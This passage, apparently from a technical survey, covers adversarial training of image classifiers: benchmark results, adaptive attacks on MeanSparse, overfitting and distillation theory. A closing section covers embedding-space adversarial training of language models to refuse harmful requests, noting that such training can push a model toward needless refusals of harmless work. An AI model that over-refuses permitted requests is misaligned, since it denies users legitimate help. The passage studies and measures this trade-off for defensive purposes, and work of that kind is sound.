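| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained has 87.14 per cent clean accuracy and 44.04 per cent accuracy under attack on the same leaderboard. Since then, clean accuracy has risen by 6.5 points and accuracy under attack by almost 30.

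The ImageNet figure is probably too high. MeanSparse modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it raised the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, but attacks adapted to the modification cut this to 73.10. A second CIFAR-10 network rose from 71.07 to an apparent 72.08, then fell to 68.94 under adapted attacks. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, from an apparent 44.78 to 42.25. A team that adds a component after adversarial training should therefore test the result with attacks designed for that component.

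*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet accuracy, 71.0 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks, from a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The network's accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks was also about 14 and 13 points above the previous best for networks that, like it, were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

These figures don't show how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained to be robust, because they include no standard networks for comparison. Bunzel collected published accuracies of standard networks and compared them with the clean accuracies of 186 robust models. The table covers the 90 models for which he found the accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same architecture. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means the robust model was less accurate.

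| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.92 | −15.76 to −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | −4.04 | −6.95 to −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | −13.96 | −21.52 to −6.90 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −20.51 to +0.39 |

These averages mix old and new models. The mean clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 per cent for those published in 2024, so a new robust model should lose less clean accuracy than the average. But many of Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, and a standard network trained with a modern recipe would widen the gap between standard and robust models.

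For the other models, Bunzel used baselines with a related architecture, so those comparisons are less reliable. His baseline for the large WideResNet-70-16 is a smaller network with 95.34 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 96.0 per cent of another small network. He also reports that the CIFAR-100 model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, which is 75.13 per cent accurate on clean images, trails its baseline by 20.21 points. He calculated that gap from the same 95.34 per cent, which is a CIFAR-10 accuracy. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75 per cent on CIFAR-100, which reduces the gap to 5.6 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the robust model is larger and learned from 50 million synthetic images. The only sure way to measure how much clean accuracy is lost through robust training is to train a standard network with the same architecture, data and augmentation.

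### What size, data and computing time buy

Entries on RobustBench that come from the same paper share most of their training method, so they give a fairer view of what network size does. Four CIFAR-10 networks from a 2021 paper on data augmentation each used a million synthetic images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
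| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50 | 64.58 |

Larger networks did better on both measures until the last increase in size, which raised the parameter count by about 50% but gained only 0.38 points under attack.

Every row in the next table uses a WideResNet-70-16, but the additional training images vary. The rows come from different papers and also differ in other details.

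| Additional images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million from a better image generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 92.23 | 66.56 |

More data raised both clean and robust accuracy, which supports the idea that adversarial training loses accuracy partly because it has too few examples. The quality of the synthetic images also seems to matter, since 50 million from the better generator raised accuracy more than 100 million from an earlier one.

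Without additional images, size helps much less. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with weight perturbation (explained below) reaches 56.17 per cent accuracy under attack. The WideResNet-70-16 in the first row is only one point better, with more than five times as many parameters. With 300 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-82-8 reaches 71.59 per cent under attack and 93.11 per cent on clean images. Both figures are within about two points of the leading network's, and the WideResNet-82-8 has roughly a fifth as many parameters. A team with a limited budget should therefore look for more and better data before moving to the largest network.

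The attack also adds a lot of computation. With ten steps of projected gradient descent, each parameter update needs ten gradients with respect to the input and one with respect to the parameters, about eleven times the work of standard training. Methods that need less computation can do as well at moderate radii. On a WideResNet-34-10, two of them reach 41.47 and 44.83 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 44.04 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture.

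Testing also takes a lot of computation, since each adversarial example can require dozens of passes through the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reduced this computation by attacking only a fixed quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a point above those on the leaderboard. Such a subset is accurate enough to follow a training run but not to rank two models that differ by less than a point.

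### A larger radius and a weaker attack

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation radius grows, even for networks trained with a strong attack. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a PreActResNet-18 trained with ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10 reached robust accuracies of 46.95, 33.30, 22.29 and 11.48 per cent at four increasing radii. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10 per cent under any attack, so at the largest radius the trained network did little better than one that ignores the image. Similarly, robust linear regression sets every coefficient to zero once the radius is large enough.

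Single-step training can fail more suddenly. N-FGSM is the fast gradient sign method with random noise added to the input first. AAER adds a regulariser intended to prevent the failure. On CIFAR-100, the same network had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Smallest perturbation | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68 | 14.57 | 10.30 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 22.93 | 14.73 | 10.35 | 3.46 |
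| Ten-step attack | 23.78 | 15.61 | 10.93 | 4.13 |

At the first three sizes, the single-step method is within about a point of the ten-step one. At the fourth, it gives no robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the whole ball. Training can therefore reduce the loss at the point the single step reaches while leaving it high at other points in the ball, which a stronger attack then finds.

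The training loss does not reveal the problem, because it is computed on the same single-step attacks that the network trains on. Anyone who uses single-step training should regularly run a multi-step attack on a few hundred held-out images. If the multi-step loss rises while the single-step loss keeps falling, the remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and use more steps, a smaller radius or a regulariser.

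### Robust overfitting

A slower kind of overfitting also affects multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. The simplest remedy is to keep the parameters from the peak. Their WideResNet-34-20 has 53.42 per cent accuracy under attack on RobustBench, more than nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network, although it is twice as wide.

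In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) attribute the decline to training images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six training methods, and examined each network at its peak. They call an image unlearnable if all 60 networks got it wrong and learnable if all 60 got it right. The last column is calculated from the training set size of 50,000 images.

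| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The larger networks fail consistently on far fewer images, so most of the unlearnable images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted. Between 43 and 64 per cent of the images belong to neither group, so the division is less clear-cut than Lee and Chung's description of a consistent partition suggests.

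Their theory uses a two-layer network and inputs made of several patches. One patch carries a robust feature that indicates the label, and the others contain only noise. In most examples the informative feature is one that the network can represent. In a few it is a feature that the network cannot represent at all. Training then goes through these stages:

1. The network learns the feature it can represent, and the loss on the ordinary examples falls. Their gradients fade.
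2. The loss on the unlearnable examples stays high, so their gradients persist.
3. The network can reduce this loss only by memorising the noise in at least one of those examples.
4. The memorised noise gives an adversary a direction in which to push new inputs, including those whose feature the network has learned.

By Theorem 4.7, robust error on new learnable inputs goes to zero if every example is learnable. With a few unlearnable examples, that error is at least about one half, even though the network has learned the right feature.

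The proof of this failure is easier because it assumes that the attack can change only the informative patch during training but every patch at test time. Training therefore never penalises the sensitivity to noise that the test attack exploits. Lee and Chung argue that failure under such an idealised attack shows that the problem is intrinsic, but their proof does not show whether a training attack on all the patches would prevent the failure.

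Their experiments on real images do not have this restriction. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20 per cent of the learnable ones, and trained ResNet-18 networks on them. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew as the number of unlearnable images increased. This supports the proposed cause, although harder images could also reduce test accuracy in other ways.

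### Teachers, confidence and when to stop

Lee and Chung's main subject is adversarial distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the probabilities of a robust teacher on attacked images. With two classes, let z be the student's score for the correct class on an attacked input, σ(z) the probability that this score implies, and p the teacher's probability for the correct class. Differentiating the distillation loss with respect to z gives

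σ(z) − p.

On an image that the student cannot learn, z stays near zero and σ(z) near ½. If the teacher's probability p for the label is close to 1, the gradient stays at about −½, as it would with ordinary labels. If p is ½, the gradient vanishes and training does not push the student to memorise the noise.

The theory thus predicts that a teacher's confidence on unlearnable images matters more than its own robustness. Lee and Chung compared two teachers, averaging the results over five distillation methods. They measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a teacher is certain and 2.30 when it gives ten classes equal probability. If the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally, an entropy of 0.059 corresponds to about 99 per cent on one class, and 1.882 to about 46 per cent. The teachers' own robust accuracies come from RobustBench.

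| Measure | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy under attack | 66.10 | 57.71 |
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Student's fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The less robust teacher's student was almost ten points more robust than the other teacher's student. The less robust teacher was trained with low-temperature distillation, which may have made it less confident on many images, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the unlearnable images. Across a larger collection of public models, teachers with higher entropy on unlearnable images again tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust students.

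The table is also relevant to calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Two adversarially trained teachers differed widely in their confidence on the unlearnable images, which are those that small networks consistently get wrong. Neither adversarial training nor high robust accuracy determines how confident a network will be, so a user who relies on its probabilities has to check them separately, on both clean and attacked images.

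The two students' clean accuracies differed by less than a percentage point, so monitoring clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Robust accuracy should be monitored instead, on held-out images and with the same multi-step attack throughout the run. These images should be separate from the test set, because choosing the stopping point on the test set would bias the final result upwards.

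Stopping at the peak would have recovered only part of the difference between the students. Adding each student's drop in accuracy to its final accuracy under 20-step attacks gives peaks of roughly 50 and 55 per cent. Lee and Chung also found that a network from its own peak makes a good teacher for a second network of the same kind, while one from the end of training makes the overfitting worse. This is a reason to keep the peak checkpoint if a model will later be distilled.

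### Sensitivity to the input

For small radii, robust training acts as a penalty on the size of the input gradient g. At 8/255 this is no longer enough, because the gradient can change inside the ball. Let γ be the largest difference, anywhere in the ball, between the true loss and its straight-line approximation ℓ(x) + δ·g. By definition,

worst loss ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖* + γ.

Robustness requires both a small gradient and a small γ, because a network with a small gradient at every training image can still be easy to attack if γ is large.

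Several RobustBench entries use methods that directly regularise the gradient or the curvature. A WideResNet-40-8 trained to keep the loss close to linear around each image has 86.28 per cent accuracy on clean images and 52.84 per cent under attack. A ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on curvature has 38.50 per cent accuracy under attack. These results suggest that local linearity accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves.

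Another method trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images, as they do in adversarially trained networks. The network reaches 93.79 per cent clean accuracy but only 0.26 per cent under attack. Such gradients are therefore not evidence of robustness, and inspecting them is not a reliable stopping rule or a substitute for testing with an attack.

Adversarial training also changes how a network responds to image changes that the adversary never used. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: standard training, adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), TRADES, and MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified examples. They measured sensitivity in the last layer before the class scores. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect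 to a set of image changes, and let

G = E[JᵀJ].

For a change v of length one, vᵀGv is the average squared response of the layer to a small movement along v. The comparison then has three steps:

1. Choose a family of changes, here 32 smooth deformations of the image.
2. For each class, subtract the average G of one group of networks from that of the other. The eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues are the deformations on which the groups differ most.
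3. Apply those deformations to new images, and measure how much they lower the correct class's lead in networks that took no part in step 2.

The final score is the fall caused by the deformations from one end of the spectrum minus the fall caused by those from the other. The groups differed by these average amounts:

| Groups compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
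| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |

PGD and MART differed little, while TRADES and MART differed slightly but consistently. Switching from standard to robust training therefore changed the network's sensitivity much more than switching between robust methods did.

In the three comparisons with standard training, the selected deformations separated the groups better than three kinds of control deformation in all ten splits of the networks. The p-value of 0.00098 is the smallest possible with ten paired comparisons, but the splits reuse the same networks, so they are not independent experiments. The score also depends on the scale of the class scores, and the main comparison combines a change in overall sensitivity with a change in which deformations the network responds to most.

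A single robust accuracy for ℓ∞ noise does not show how adversarial training has changed a network's sensitivity to different kinds of input change. People who use adversarial training therefore have reason to test ordinary changes, such as small shifts and warps, alongside the attack.

### Why distances between weights mislead

Subtracting a deep network's standard weights from its robust ones gives a measure of parameter shift that is hard to interpret, because very different weights can compute the same function.

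The network f(x) = max(0, x₁) + 2 max(0, x₂) has two hidden units. The first has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and the second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 2. Swapping the two units leaves f unchanged but moves the parameter vector by √6 (about 2.45), nearly its full length of √7 (about 2.65). A layer with 100 units has 100! orderings, and there is no reason to expect two training runs from different random starting points to reach the same one.

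Like the doubling and halving described earlier, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the distance but not the function. It also changes sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For squared error, the curvature becomes 100 times as large along the outgoing weights and a hundredth as large along the incoming weights. A robust network may therefore look flatter than a standard one only because its weights are scaled differently.

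Large networks have many minimisers that compute different functions away from the training data, so two training runs can differ even after a researcher has matched their units and scales. The distance between a standard and a robust network includes this variation. The minimum control is the distance between two standard networks trained with different seeds. If the robust network is instead made by brief adversarial fine-tuning of the standard one, the units usually stay aligned and the shift is easier to attribute to the robust training.

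Sharpness can still be a useful training target if the method controls for scale. Adversarial weight perturbation minimises the loss after an attack on both the inputs and the weights, where the attack can change each layer's weights by at most a fraction of their norm. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way has 85.36 per cent clean accuracy and 56.17 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 84.92 and 53.08 per cent for TRADES. This three-point gain under attack required no larger network or extra images, but each update needs an additional gradient computation.

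Comparing the functions that networks compute avoids most of these difficulties, because predictions on the same images, losses under the same attack and the sensitivity matrix G do not depend on how a network orders its hidden units. Theoretical work has made a similar shift. Lee and Chung cite earlier work that found a fixed neural tangent kernel insufficient to explain robustness, and they analyse a network as it learns its features.

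### Features for other tasks

Clean accuracy on the training task can also be a poor indicator of what a network has learned. Salman and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet, using ℓ2 attacks of various radii for the robust ones, and reused them on twelve other image datasets. In one set of tests they trained only a linear classifier on the network's fixed features, and in the other they retrained the whole network. The table gives clean accuracies in per cent, first for the standard network and then for the robust one.

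| New task | Fixed features | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 / 95.50 | 97.72 / 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 / 81.16 | 86.20 / 89.22 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 / 44.24 | 86.19 / 86.26 |
| Cars | 44.54 / 51.35 | 91.37 / 91.37 |
| Flowers | 91.83 / 92.05 | 97.13 / 96.94 |
| Mean of all twelve | 68.5 / 73.6 | 86.6 / 87.3 |

With fixed features, the robust networks had the higher average on every dataset, though some differences were negligible. The two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and without them the mean advantage was 2.7 points. Retraining the whole network removed most of the difference. Robust networks also did better as starting points for object detection and outlining objects in images.

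These gains in transfer came despite a large loss of accuracy on ImageNet. For one architecture, training at a radius of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66 to 56.78 per cent but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 after retraining from 96.08 to 97.27 per cent. Among networks trained at the same radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, although raising one tends to lower the other.

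The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other new tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with fine detail need a smaller radius, because training at a large radius makes a network ignore small differences. To test this, they shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with radius in a similar way across the twelve datasets, which fits the explanation.

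As networks became wider, transfer accuracy kept rising for robust networks but levelled off or fell for standard ones. A team that wants a network mainly for its features should therefore try several radii, starting well below those used for defence, and choose the one that gives the best accuracy on the new task. The benefit is likely to be largest when the team has too little data or computing time to retrain the whole network.

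### Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, and replacing one token with another is not a small change in any norm. Adversarial training can instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its tokens. For a sequence of embeddings e(x), the inner problem is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; e(x) + δ, y),

which projected gradient descent can approximate as it does for images. Most points in the ball do not correspond to any text, so this is a stand-in for attacks that real users could type, and low loss in the ball does not guarantee safety against them.

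The effect of a given radius ε also depends on the length of the embeddings. If training doubles that length and later layers compensate, the model's outputs on ordinary text stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε is half as large relative to the embeddings. Freezing the embeddings, or setting ε as a fraction of their length, prevents training from weakening the attack in this way.

When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, the target output y is a refusal, so a model that refuses everything has the lowest possible robust loss on those requests. Training therefore needs a second loss on harmless requests and ordinary tasks. The increase in clean loss comes from both worse answers and needless refusals.

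Average loss can hide changes in how a model responds to harmful requests, because such requests are rare in normal use. Suppose a model receives one harmful request in every thousand, and adversarial training raises its refusal rate from 60 to 95 per cent on harmful requests and from 1 to 6 per cent on harmless ones. Per thousand requests, the training prevents about 0.35 harmful answers and adds about 50 refusals of harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Developers should therefore track the two refusal rates separately, along with performance on ordinary tasks, and use all three measures to choose the radius and the stopping point.
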